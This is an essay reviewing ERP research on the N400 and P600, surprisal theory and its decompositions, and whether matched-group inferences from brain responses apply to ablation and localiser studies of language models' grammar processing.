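According to surprisal theory, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal:

effort ∝ −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10, so the second should take five times the effort. Before language models were good enough to supply these probabilities, experimenters asked people to complete sentences and counted how many chose a given word. That method gives zero for both absurd words and sensible but rare ones, while a language model can assign them different probabilities.

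Surprisal predicts the N400. In 2015 Frank and colleagues computed surprisal with three kinds of language model that predate the Transformer, and found that it was strongly related to the N400 in people reading ordinary English sentences. Later studies found that surprisal from Transformers predicts ERPs better.

However, surprisal depends only on a model's output. The psycholinguist Roger Levy called it a "causal bottleneck" because the way a model arrives at a probability has no effect on the predicted effort. Two models that assign the same probabilities by different mechanisms therefore lead to the same predicted N400s, and EEG data cannot separate them through surprisal. Surprisal can separate two models that tie on a grammar test only if their probabilities differ, which is already a difference in behaviour.

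### Unexpected words that fit the topic

Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, argue that ordinary text makes surprisal look like a better explanation of the N400 than it is. In ordinary text, expected words also tend to be related in meaning to what came before. To separate expectation from association, they reanalysed three German experiments with 40, 26 and 30 participants. One used sentences like these:

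| Sentences | "Menu" related to context | "Menu" expected | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu | Yes | Yes | Baseline | Baseline |
| John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu | Yes | No | No increase | Larger |
| John entered the apartment. Before long, he opened the menu | No | No | Larger | Larger, after correction |

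Surprisal could explain the N400 only if "menu" had the same surprisal in the first two rows, and the P600 only if "menu" had a higher surprisal in the second row than in the first, so no model's surprisal can explain both.

Krieger and colleagues took surprisal from three German models with 176 million, 876 million and 13 billion parameters. For each participant, electrode and moment in time they fitted a line:

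voltage = β₀ + β₁ × surprisal + error

They then averaged the fitted voltages for each type of sentence and checked whether the differences between types matched those in the recorded voltages. This test is stricter than checking whether surprisal is a significant predictor. Surprisal was a significant predictor in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, experiment and time window, including several in which it predicted the wrong pattern.

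In the restaurant experiment, the largest model gave "menu" a higher surprisal after John left the restaurant than after he entered it. That is sensible, but it predicts an N400 difference that people didn't show. The smallest model gave "menu" almost the same surprisal in both cases, apparently because it relied on the association between restaurants and menus, and so it fitted the N400 better. None of the models captured the P600 pattern.

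The P600 result depends on a correction. In the apartment sentences, a long-lasting N400 hid the P600 over much of the scalp, so Krieger and colleagues re-estimated the voltages from people's ratings of association and plausibility, holding association constant. The corrected voltages can differ between sentence types only through the plausibility ratings, so the comparison partly tests whether surprisal follows those ratings. The result still counts against the models, but less directly than a mismatch with the raw recordings would.

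The other two experiments gave mixed results. In one, people read that someone sharpened or ate an axe, with a clause about stacking wood or watching a film between the verb and "axe". Both the verb and the clause affected the N400, but only the verb affected the P600. The two larger models matched this pattern, except that they wrongly predicted a small effect of the clause on the P600. In the last experiment, a story repeated the word "tourist" several times before someone "dismissed", "weighed" or "signed" the tourist. The N400 didn't differ between the three verbs, but the P600 grew as the sentences became less plausible. Surprisal separated "dismissed" from the other two verbs but hardly distinguished "weighed" from "signed".

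Krieger and colleagues conclude that the P600 is the better measure of how unexpected a word really is. This suggestion is useful for research on grammar because they also cite evidence that the N400 is generally insensitive to syntactically unexpected words, although Tanner and van Hell found that some people do respond to grammatical errors with an N400. But the three experiments varied plausibility and association, not grammaticality, and the models differed in size and training data, so we can't tell from them whether models with equal grammar scores would predict different ERPs.

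### Splitting surprisal in two

If one number can't explain both components, two numbers might. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, propose that readers first form a quick guess about a word, based partly on what they expected, and then correct it to match what is on the page. The quick guess is a probability distribution over possible words w, given the context c and the actual word x:

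p_λ(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) × e^(−λ d(w, x))

Here p₀ is the language model's probability for each word, and d measures how much w differs from x in spelling and meaning. The number λ sets how much weight the actual word gets. At λ = 0 the reader ignores it, and as λ grows the guess settles on the word that is really there. The surprisal of x then splits into two parts:

shallow surprisal: A = KL(p_λ ‖ p₀)

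deep surprisal: B = −ln P(x | c) − A

Shallow surprisal measures how far the quick guess moves from the reader's expectations, and Li and Futrell take it to be proportional to the N400. Deep surprisal is the surprisal that remains when the reader replaces the guess with the actual word, and it should be proportional to the P600.

Their example comes from an experiment by Ryskin and colleagues, in which people read "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing" followed by "anecdote" or an unsuitable word. Suppose a model gives "anecdote" a probability of 0.6, and "hearse" and "antidote" 0.001 each. Let λ be 1, and let "anecdote" be at a distance of 3 from "antidote" and 15 from "hearse", with all other words too distant to matter. These numbers are invented, but they show how the split works:

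| Final word | Total surprisal | Shallow part (N400) | Deep part (P600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hearse | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| antidote | 6.9 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

(The values are in natural-log units.) Nothing close to "hearse" fits the sentence, so the reader's quick guess has to be "hearse" itself. "Antidote" looks enough like "anecdote" for the reader to guess the expected word first and correct it later. A grammatical error such as "an amusing anecdotes" works the same way, because the correct form is close in both spelling and meaning. The account therefore doesn't need separate systems for grammar and meaning to explain why grammatical errors often produce a P600.

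In the human data, "hearse" produced an N400, "anecdotes" a P600, and "antidote" smaller versions of both. Li and Futrell's simulation, which used GPT-2 for p₀, reproduced this pattern. Across individual trials, shallow surprisal predicted the N400 (t = −7.32) only slightly better than ordinary surprisal did (t = −6.71). The main improvement was for the P600, which deep surprisal predicted (t = 2.79) and ordinary surprisal did not (t = −0.54). Deep surprisal also predicted the P600 in one of two further experiments analysed this way, but not reliably in the other (t = 1.55).

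Two choices helped the simulations match the human results. Li and Futrell set λ separately for each experiment, picking the value that gave a pattern like the human one. They also generated candidate guesses by prompting GPT-3 with worked examples, one of which, "The hearty meal was devouring", is a sample sentence from an experiment they later simulated. The storyteller experiment has no such overlap with the prompt, but they still chose its λ this way.

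Levy's bottleneck still mostly applies to the split. Two models with identical probabilities would give the same p₀, and the researchers supply λ and the spelling distance. Only the distance in meaning depends on GPT-2's internals, specifically its word vectors. The split could therefore differ between models with the same output, but the difference would reflect their word vectors rather than how they check agreement. Li and Futrell used a single model for the probabilities, so they didn't compare models.

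### Reading times at grammatical errors

In *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021), Wilcox, Vani and Levy collected word-by-word reaction times on 16 sets of syntactic tests and compared them with the probabilities from four language models. They counted people as correct when the ungrammatical version took longer, much as researchers score models. People and models were about equally accurate on this measure, but the models predicted less slowing at the errors than people showed.

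Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the effect. Suppose each bit of surprisal adds 15 milliseconds to reading time. A model that gives "is" a probability of 0.51 and "are" 0.49 predicts that the wrong verb will take about 1 millisecond longer. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 predicts about 100 milliseconds. If people slow down by 150 milliseconds, both models underestimate the effect, the first by much more.

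The shortfall could mean that people do something extra at an error, such as going back over the sentence, which next-word prediction doesn't capture. Or the models of the time could have put too much probability on ungrammatical words. These explanations, one about processing and the other about knowledge, can't be distinguished by reaction times alone. The models are old, but larger ones haven't necessarily closed the gap. Krieger and colleagues cite several studies in which smaller models fitted human reading times better than larger ones did.

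*Hierarchical syntactic structure in human-like language models* (Wolfman, Dunagan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the comparison between models that is needed. The researchers tested surprisal from two Transformers against fMRI recordings. The two have the same architecture, but only one builds an explicit tree for each sentence. The researchers concluded that word-by-word models of human comprehension need hierarchical structure. But sharing an architecture doesn't make two models equally good at grammar. Qian and colleagues found that learning to predict trees raised grammar scores by about six to eight points, so a model that builds trees might fit brain data better because it is better at grammar. To rule this out, researchers would need to equalise the two models' grammar scores first, for instance by training the plain model for longer.

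### The P600 as an error signal

Hartmut Fitz and Franklin Chang proposed in 2019 that ERPs reflect learning. To adjust a network's parameters, the training procedure sends the prediction error backwards from the output through the connections. Fitz and Chang suggested that the brain does something similar after every word, and that the P600 is the error arriving at a deeper layer. This would explain why the N400 comes before the P600, since the error starts at the output and takes time to reach deeper layers.

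Verwijmeren (2024), in *A neural network simulation of event-related potentials*, gives the calculation for a hidden unit k:

δₖ = yₖ(1 − yₖ) Σⱼ δⱼwₖⱼ

Here yₖ is the unit's activation, between 0 and 1, and wₖⱼ is the strength of its connection to output unit j. The output error δⱼ is the probability the network gave word j, minus 1 if that word occurred. The simulated P600 is the sum of |δₖ| over the hidden units.

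Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.5 and connects to "is" with a strength of 2 and to "are" with a strength of −2. The network gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1. If the next word is "are", the output errors are 0.9 and −0.9, and the hidden unit's error is 0.25 × (1.8 + 1.8) = 0.9. If the next word is "is", the hidden unit's error is only 0.1 in size.

Unlike surprisal, this measure depends on the network's internal workings. In a second network, the unit might have an activation of 0.99 and connections of about 1 and −1. It would push the output towards "is" just as strongly, so the prediction for this sentence could be the same. But yₖ(1 − yₖ) would be about 0.01 instead of 0.25, and the error at "are" would be about 0.02 instead of 0.9. Two networks can therefore make the same prediction with the same confidence but have very different simulated P600s. However, the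 difference could come only from how active the units are.

### Simulated learners of Spanish

Verwijmeren used this measure to simulate English speakers learning Spanish. The networks were small, with 50 hidden units, and learned artificial languages modelled on English and Spanish. Each bilingual network trained on its English sentences for five passes, then on sentences in both languages for 45 more. A comparison group learned only Spanish. Verwijmeren trained 60 bilingual networks and kept the 40 that conveyed meanings most accurately.

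The test sentences contained errors in tense, which the two languages mark in a similar way, in the number of the article ("los padre"), which English "the" doesn't show, or in the gender of the article ("la padre"), which English lacks. At the end of training, the average errors in the hidden layer were as follows:

| Violation | Learners: ungrammatical | Learners: grammatical | Spanish only: ungrammatical | Spanish only: grammatical |
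|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 15.22 | 1.15 | 6.26 | 0.00 |
| Number of article | 11.49 | 4.11 | 12.45 | 0.00 |
| Gender of article | 4.24 | 1.09 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Networks that learned Spanish as a second language had a smaller simulated P600 for number errors than for tense errors, while networks trained only on Spanish had a larger one. This reversal is good evidence that the first language influenced the measure. Verwijmeren had predicted a reduced response to number errors, as some studies of people have found, but expected it especially early in learning, whereas in the simulation it appeared late. When the networks were first exposed to Spanish, the difference in simulated P600 between ungrammatical and grammatical sentences was about 4.2 for number and 0.8 for tense.

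The simulation failed more clearly on gender. The students in Tokowicz and MacWhinney's experiment, which the simulation imitated, showed a P600 to gender errors, but the networks showed little response, and those trained only on Spanish showed almost none. Verwijmeren suspects that the design caused this, because the messages the networks learned to express included tense and number but not grammatical gender.

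The two groups of networks weren't matched on grammar. By the end, learners' Spanish sentences had the right sequence of parts of speech 85.65% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the Spanish-only group. This score also ignores gender, since "la" and "el" are both articles. With networks this small, it would be easy to run a matched comparison by stopping the Spanish-only group early or testing both groups on minimal pairs.

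Li and Futrell tested a version of the learning account on their own set of experiments and found it less accurate than their two-part surprisal. The learning account's main advantage is that it predicts how ERPs should change as someone learns, which two-part surprisal doesn't do by itself.

### Looking for an N400 across layers

The error-signal account describes what happens after a network has seen the actual word and compared it with its prediction. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) instead examines how a model processes an implausible word from its first layer to its last. It assumes that depth in the network roughly corresponds to time in the brain.

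The model was Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers gave it 1,520 sentences, half of which ended implausibly, as in "The baker near the school bakes sunlight" instead of "bread". For each layer, they averaged all the activations for a sentence into a single number and trained a classifier to tell implausible sentences from plausible ones using only that number.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou scored the classifier by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen implausible sentence above a randomly chosen plausible one. Guessing gives 0.5. Performance was reliably above chance only in layers 18 to 30 and peaked at 0.723 in layer 22. They compare this late appearance to theories of human reading in which people work out a sentence's structure before fully interpreting its meaning.

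That comparison averages over every word and every dimension, which discards nearly everything a layer represents, so a failure in layer 10 doesn't mean that layer 10 has no information about the anomaly. A classifier that could use the whole vector might succeed in a much earlier layer. The classifier's success is also ambiguous. "Bread" and "sunlight" are different kinds of noun, and the same nouns could appear in both the training and test sentences, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The classifier may have learned to recognise the nouns used as anomalies, regardless of whether they fitted the verb. Using each noun in both plausible and implausible sentences would help to rule this out.

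The experiment tested only one model and included no grammatical errors, so it provides no direct evidence about models that judge grammar alike. Researchers could extend its method by giving two equally accurate models the same sentences with agreement errors and comparing the depth at which each starts to distinguish them from correct sentences. They would need to repeat the comparison with different seeds, and with a probe that can read more than an average, before drawing conclusions from a gap of a few layers.

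### Hierarchical and linear grammars

Other researchers borrow the design of a brain-imaging experiment without looking for a particular brain signal. In 2003 Musso and colleagues taught German speakers rules from Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that depended only on counting word positions. Brain areas involved in language responded to the real rules but not to the invented ones. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) adapted this design for six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

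Researchers wrote nine hierarchical grammars, which follow ordinary rules of English, Italian or Japanese, and nine linear ones. One of the linear rules inserts "doesn't" at a fixed position, so that "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is correct and "a woman reads a chapter doesn't" is wrong. Each prompt gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to judge a new sentence with a yes or no. In English and Italian, the models were more accurate on hierarchical grammars than on linear ones (p < 0.001).

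The researchers then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer and selected the top 1% for each grammar. Two hierarchical grammars shared significantly more of these neurons than a hierarchical and a linear grammar did (p < 0.001). To test the neurons' role, the researchers ablated the hierarchical set, then an equally large linear set and a random set.

Neuroscientists regard a double dissociation as strong evidence for separate mechanisms. Here it would mean that ablating the hierarchical set lowers accuracy on hierarchical grammars more than ablating the linear set does, and that the reverse holds for linear grammars. The first effect was significant. The second went in the expected direction on average but wasn't significant, so the word "disjoint" in the paper's title is too strong.

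Some of the overlap also has a simpler possible explanation. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made every ungrammatical sentence in the hierarchical grammars by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". In English, this always leaves an article at the end. A model could therefore judge sentences from all three English hierarchical grammars correctly by checking whether the last word is "a" or "the", which is a rule about position. The neurons these grammars share may carry out that check and have little to do with hierarchical structure.

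Familiarity is another problem, because the models were trained on vast numbers of ordinary sentences and few with "doesn't" in the wrong place. To address this, the researchers used made-up words, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle", and found that many of the same neurons mattered. This makes it less likely that the neurons only respond to familiar words. But these sentences keep English articles, endings and word order, so they are still much more familiar than the linear ones.

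Ablation had selective effects in both Llama 3.1 models, Mistral and the larger Qwen model, but not in Llama 2 or the smallest Qwen. The researchers treat this result as an exception, but it is the most interesting one for the question of matched models. Mistral and the Llama 2 model both have about seven billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain why they differ. If two such models also judged the sentences equally well, their different responses to ablation would suggest that they organise the task differently. The researchers didn't match the models' accuracy, because they wanted to compare grammars. They suggest that specialisation may increase with scale, but applying this to the largest systems of 2026 would be extrapolation.

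### Finding the units that respond to agreement errors

Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people's brains, so neuroscientists find them in each person with a short test called a functional localiser. For example, they look for places that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. The same idea can help with language models, whose neurons are numbered arbitrarily, because it identifies units by what they respond to.

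Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied this method to grammar in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of the 67 sets in BLiMP, they found the 1% of units whose activation at the end of a sentence differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, as measured by a t-test. The selection was stable, with 63% to 95% of the units the same when they ran it separately on two halves of a set.

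They then set the selected units to zero and tested each model on sentence pairs not used to find them. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed the same number of random units. The units therefore matter for the judgements, although the average effect is modest. This test measured accuracy only on the phenomenon used to select the units, so it can't establish that they are specific to one kind of grammar.

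Different kinds of agreement shared some of their units. The overlap was 15% to 23% among subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these cats"), and agreement between pronouns such as "themselves" and the words they refer to, compared with 6% to 8% between these and other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for language models. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 sets, which counts against a general-purpose syntax unit, at least by this definition.

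One control weakens the agreement result. It used grammatical sentences in which nouns or verbs had been replaced with others of similar length and frequency, which made the meaning odd without breaking any grammatical rule. Units selected with these sentences overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, only slightly below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement and well above the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to anything unexpected.

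The effect of ablation also varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral, 0.76 in DeepSeek, and between about 4 and 5.5 in the other four. This looks much like the human experiments in which two groups take the same test and only one shows the expected response. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues were comparing grammatical phenomena, not models. They didn't select models with equal BLiMP scores, and a model that starts near chance on a phenomenon has less accuracy to lose.

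Even if Gemma and DeepSeek did start with equal accuracy, the gap could have several explanations. DeepSeek might spread the same computation over more units, so that removing 1% does little harm. It might have backup units that give the same answer, or the selected units might respond to the error without influencing the model's choice. Researchers could begin to separate these possibilities by matching the two models' starting accuracy on each phenomenon, ablating increasing proportions of units and plotting how quickly accuracy falls. If DeepSeek's accuracy fell in the same way but only after more units were removed, the models would probably differ in how widely they spread the computation.

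## Whether the inference from brain responses carries over to neural networks

If Gemma and DeepSeek did have equal grammar scores, it would be tempting to conclude from their different reactions to ablation that they process grammar differently. Neurolinguists reason this way when two groups of people show different ERPs. Meulman and colleagues spell out the assumption behind such studies: the more similar the response, "the more similar the underlying neural and cognitive processing mechanisms". For groups who judge sentences equally well, the argument has four steps:

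1. The two groups judge the sentences equally well.
2. A particular brain response tracks a particular process, such as repairing the structure of a sentence.
3. That response differs between the groups.
4. So the groups process the sentences differently.

Loose matching and small samples often weaken steps 1 and 3. But even a perfect match in judgements would only rule out the explanation that one group knows the grammar less well. All the evidence that the groups process sentences differently has to come from the brain response, so the argument depends on what that response means.

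### What the P600 reflects

ERP researchers usually assume that each component reflects specific computational operations (Brouwer and Crocker, 2017, *On the Proper Treatment of the N400 and P600 in Language Comprehension*). Meulman and colleagues used the P600 as their main measure of native-like processing because the earlier negativities vary too much among native speakers. Researchers still disagree about which operation the P600 reflects.

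On the traditional account, the P600 reflects syntactic repair. "The lawyer charged the defendant was lying" is grammatical, but many readers first take the defendant to be the person charged, and have to revise that reading at "was". Osterhout and colleagues found a P600 there, and its size depended on how strongly the verb favoured the wrong reading. But Kaan and colleagues found a P600 at the last word of "Emily wondered who the performer in the concert had imitated", where the reader has to connect "who" to the verb but has nothing to repair.

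In *The linguistic processes underlying the P600*, Gouvea, Phillips and colleagues (2010) review both findings and propose that the P600 reflects both building and removing syntactic relations. On their account, it starts once the reader has retrieved the words to be connected, and its size and duration depend on how much structure the reader builds. In their own experiment, errors and misleading sentences produced a clear P600, while long-distance connections produced a less reliable one.

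Sentences can also produce a P600 when their grammar is fine but their meaning is odd, as in "The hearty meal was devouring the kids". Aurnhammer (2023), in *The P600 as a continuous index of integration effort*, therefore treats the P600 as a graded measure of how hard a word is to integrate.

The most serious challenge to the traditional account is that some researchers think the P600 is a late P3. The P3 (or P300) is a positive deflection that follows rare events relevant to a person's task. In a typical experiment, people watch a stream of letters and look for one that appears a fifth of the time. On this view, the P600 occurs because a reader notices an important event, which in the grammar experiments happens to be a grammatical error.

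Sassenhagen and Fiebach (2018), in *Finding the P3 in the P600*, trained a classifier on EEG recordings from a task of this kind. It recognised responses to syntactic errors as accurately as a classifier trained on those responses. They conclude that a P600 is not direct evidence of a language-like grammar. People show similar positivities to anomalies in music and arithmetic. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations* reports a similar positivity for syntax errors in code, but this fits either account because code has its own grammar.

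Gouvea and colleagues cite other evidence that the P600 and P3 can occur separately. It comes from Frisch, Kotz and colleagues (2003), who tested people with aphasia, some of whom had damage to the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain), on both grammatical errors and rare sounds. Gouvea and colleagues also point out that the P600 could be distinct from the P3 without being specific to language.

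Contier, Wartenburger and colleagues (2026), in *No Effect of Continuous Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation on the P3*, attempted a causal test. They electrically stimulated a nerve in the ear to try to increase the brain's release of noradrenaline, which may drive both the P3 and the P600. In 40 participants, neither component changed, but neither did the two bodily markers of noradrenaline they measured, so the stimulation may not have worked. An exploratory analysis did find a correlation between people's P3 and their P600 to syntactic errors. Contier and colleagues describe the dispute as ongoing.

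The classifier result makes it hard to treat the P600 as a pure measure of syntax, although different sources in the brain can produce similar voltages at the scalp. If the P600 partly reflects how striking an error is, learners may have a smaller one because they are less sure of their judgements or less bothered by mistakes, even if they analyse the sentence as native speakers do. *Eliciting ERP Components for Morphosyntactic Agreement Mismatches in Perfectly Grammatical Sentences* notes a related possibility, that the P600 reflects the act of sorting sentences into acceptable and unacceptable. The judgement task would then help to produce the response that researchers use to explain the judgements.

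### Whether the anterior negativity is a real component

Tanner and van Hell argued that an anterior negativity can appear in a group's average even when hardly anyone in the group has one. Molinaro and colleagues objected that if some people respond to agreement errors with an N400 and others with a P600, some studies should by chance have recruited mostly N400 responders and reported an N400 alone, but almost no studies have.

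*On the left anterior negativity (LAN) in electrophysiological studies of morphosyntactic agreement* (Tanner, 2015) answered by resampling the original data. Of the 40 participants, 31 responded mainly with a positivity (P600) and nine mainly with a negativity (N400). Tanner drew 100,000 random samples at each size from five to 40 people. The P600 was significant in about 90% of samples of ten people and 99% of samples of 15. A typical study would therefore find a P600 even if nearly a quarter of the population responded mainly with an N400. N400 responders would be the majority of a random group of 20 in only about one in 600 studies.

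This answers the objection, but it doesn't mean every anterior negativity is an artefact. Tanner's data came from a single experiment on English agreement. Individual readers can show the negativity too, especially for errors of gender agreement in Spanish. In *Gateway to Syntax*, Martin-Loeches, Sommer and colleagues (2026) pooled data from 76 people and traced the negativity mainly to the left frontal operculum, a region near the areas traditionally associated with language. They speculate that this region checks predictions about the form of words, including their pronunciation. However, they chose data sets in which the average already showed a typical anterior negativity, so their result can't show how often the negativity is real.

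Not every syntactic error produces it, either. In *Verbing nouns and nouning verbs*, words of the wrong category produced an N400 followed by a P600. After looking at individual participants, the researchers doubted that anyone relied on a single mechanism reflected by just one of these components.

### Reasoning backwards with probabilities

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) examines a similar problem in brain imaging. Researchers often observe activity in a brain area and conclude that their participants were using a certain process, because that process activated the same area in earlier studies. Poldrack calls this reverse inference. It isn't logically valid, because other processes may activate the area too, but it can still provide evidence.

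Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Let S mean that two groups use the same process, D that they use different ones, and R that their brain responses differ:

P(D | R) = P(R | D) P(D) / [ P(R | D) P(D) + P(R | S) P(S) ]

Suppose we start out thinking that the same process and different processes are equally likely. The result depends on how often the response would differ in each case. Here are two invented measures:

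| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Response differs when processes differ | 80% | 95% |
| Response differs when the process is the same | 30% | 90% |
| Probability of different processes if the response differs | 73% | 51% |
| Probability of different processes if it does not differ | 22% | 33% |

Measure B is more sensitive, but a difference on it is almost no evidence of different processes, because groups with the same process nearly always differ on it too. Finding the two groups alike would be more informative. If we had initially thought different processes only 20% likely, a difference on measure A would raise the probability to 40%, so the same process would still be more likely.

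Poldrack estimated real activation rates from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. A part of Broca's area, long associated with language, was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of the other 2,353 (8%). If a task starts with a 50% chance of involving language, activity there raises that chance to 69%. The ratio of the two rates, called the Bayes factor, is 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. A smaller region gave a factor of 4.5 and a larger one 1.7, so a more selective measure can strengthen the inference.

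Such rates are harder to estimate for ERPs in matched groups, because researchers would first need other evidence of whether the groups used the same process or different ones.

One way around this is what Henson (2006) calls forward inference, in which researchers use qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to choose between theories. Suppose one theory predicts that agreement errors and word-order errors engage the same process, and another predicts that they don't. A different pattern for each error would favour the second theory, even if nobody knew what either pattern meant. *Effects of Type of Agreement Violation and Utterance Position* similarly argues that the polarity, size, timing and scalp position of ERPs can show whether processes differ in kind or only in degree. Such comparisons are most convincing when the same people experience both conditions. To compare two groups,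 we also have to assume that the same process would produce the same pattern in both.

### One architecture for everyone

In the 1980s, Alfonso Caramazza set out what researchers must assume to learn about the healthy mind from people with brain damage. One assumption relevant here is that healthy people share the same cognitive architecture. If they didn't, researchers studying a patient's difficulties might learn only how that patient's mind had worked before the injury.

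Matched-group studies can't assume that everyone processes sentences in the same way, since they aim to show the opposite. They need the narrower assumption that a given process produces the same brain response in everybody. Shared biology makes this plausible, but the range of responses that Tanner and van Hell found among native speakers presents a difficulty. Either these speakers processed the errors differently, in which case there is no single native process to compare learners with, or the same process can produce different responses, in which case the learners' ERPs needn't reflect a different process. (Some of the variation is presumably noise.)

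The assumption is even harder to defend for networks. Engineers say that two networks have the same architecture when their layers and heads are arranged in the same way. This differs from what Caramazza meant, because networks with the same arrangement can learn different steps. Qin and colleagues' question-forming networks had identical designs and training data, but those trained from different seeds learned different rules.

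### Dissociations and a microprocessor

In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut showed that a system can behave as if it had separate parts for two abilities even when it does not. He studied a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired its pronunciation of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage to another set did the reverse, although neither set was dedicated to one kind of word. The effects also varied between equally severe lesions, which makes conclusions from single patients risky.

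The dissociation in matched-group studies is weaker than Plaut's because it goes in only one direction, with judgements staying the same while ERPs differ. A difference in the strength of one process could produce this. For example, an error signal might have a strength of 10 in one group and 5 in another. If people reject a sentence whenever the signal exceeds 3, and the P600 is proportional to the signal, both groups reject every bad sentence, but the first has a P600 twice as large. The same could happen in two language models that both choose the right verb, one by a wide margin and the other narrowly.

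Better recordings wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Its workings are known because engineers designed it. In a simulation, they could record all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

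They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need and another doesn't, but a neuroscientist who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that it contained *Donkey Kong* transistors. An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types when the chip has only one physical type.

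Jonas and Kording's chip study is a warning for anyone who ablates attention heads and labels the important ones "agreement heads". But the comparison has limits, because whether a game starts is a crude outcome that depends on a great many operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interchange interventions on minimal pairs come closer to isolating one operation.

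### What networks lack

ERP researchers dispute the meaning of the P600, but they have measured it in many people under many conditions. No internal response in language models has been measured as extensively. Surprisal can be computed for any model that exposes its probabilities, but it depends only on the model's output. A localiser that selects the most responsive 1% of units will return units in every model, whether or not they have the same function across models.

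Raw activations are even less useful. Two separately trained networks will have different activations for practically every sentence, whether they use the same algorithm or different ones. Since a difference is equally likely in both cases, by Bayes' rule finding one leaves even odds unchanged. For step 2 of the argument, researchers need an internal measure that can be the same in two networks with the same algorithm.

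Networks also have no equivalent of the millisecond timing of brain responses. A Transformer's layers run in a fixed order, but every word passes through the same number of them, so a confusing word takes no more steps than an easy one. The halfway point is layer 8 in a 16-layer model and layer 12 in a 24-layer model, but we have no reason to think that these layers correspond to the same stage of processing.

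Even within one model, the apparent timing depends on the measure. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou's classifier detected implausible endings in Phi-2 only from layer 18 onwards. They also calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the activations spread across:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is along one direction. In layers 1 to 6, implausible sentences had the higher ratio, by up to 1.9 dimensions. The difference disappeared around layer 12 and then reversed slightly. By this measure, the two kinds of sentence differed in the model more than ten layers earlier than the classifier results suggested.

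Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare the expansion and contraction to an N400 followed by a P600, but they acknowledge that the mapping is indirect and that similar timing doesn't guarantee a similar mechanism. The plausible and implausible endings used different nouns, so the early difference may have nothing to do with detecting an anomaly.

Repair also works differently in these models than in people, who can look back and reread. In a standard language model, information flows only from earlier words to later ones. When the model reaches "was" in "The lawyer charged the defendant was lying", it can't revise its vectors for "the defendant" and can only use the new information from "was" onwards.

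Native-like processing has no obvious counterpart in neural networks either. Native speakers give researchers a standard for judging learners, even if they vary more than the textbooks suggest. GPT-2's circuits may be among the best studied, but a model that works differently from GPT-2 isn't deficient for that reason. A comparison between two models can only show that they differ. This seems to me a minor limitation, since much of the trouble in the human studies comes from uncertainty about the native standard.

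In step 3, researchers must decide what to sample. In an experiment on people, each participant is normally one member of a larger population. With models, they could sample sentences, checkpoints, seeds or whole families of models. A test on 67,000 sentences gives a precise result for one trained network, but the same training procedure could have produced many others. To make a claim about the procedure, researchers need several seeds. With three seeds of each model, there are only 20 ways to divide the six networks into two groups of three, so a two-sided test that shuffles the labels cannot give a p-value below 0.10. With four seeds of each, the minimum is about 0.03.

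### What networks offer

The argument used for people therefore doesn't carry over as it stands, mainly because step 2 has no established counterpart for networks. But researchers can do things to networks that they can't do to brains, and some of these make step 2 less important.

Researchers can record every activation in a network, and in its normal evaluation mode the network responds identically each time it processes the same sentence. With no background noise to average away, they can examine sentences individually and avoid the kind of artefact that Tanner described. If swapping a component moves a model's preference 80% of the way towards the other verb on average, the swap might have much the same effect in every sentence, or it might work completely in 80% of sentences and fail in the rest. These two patterns suggest different mechanisms, and researchers can tell them apart only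 by looking at individual sentences.

When Morgan-Short and colleagues retested their learners after several months, they couldn't know how the same people would have responded without the break. But a researcher can copy a trained network exactly, train one copy further and leave the other alone. Any difference between them must come from the extra training. Repeating the whole experiment with new seeds shows whether the result depends on one starting point.

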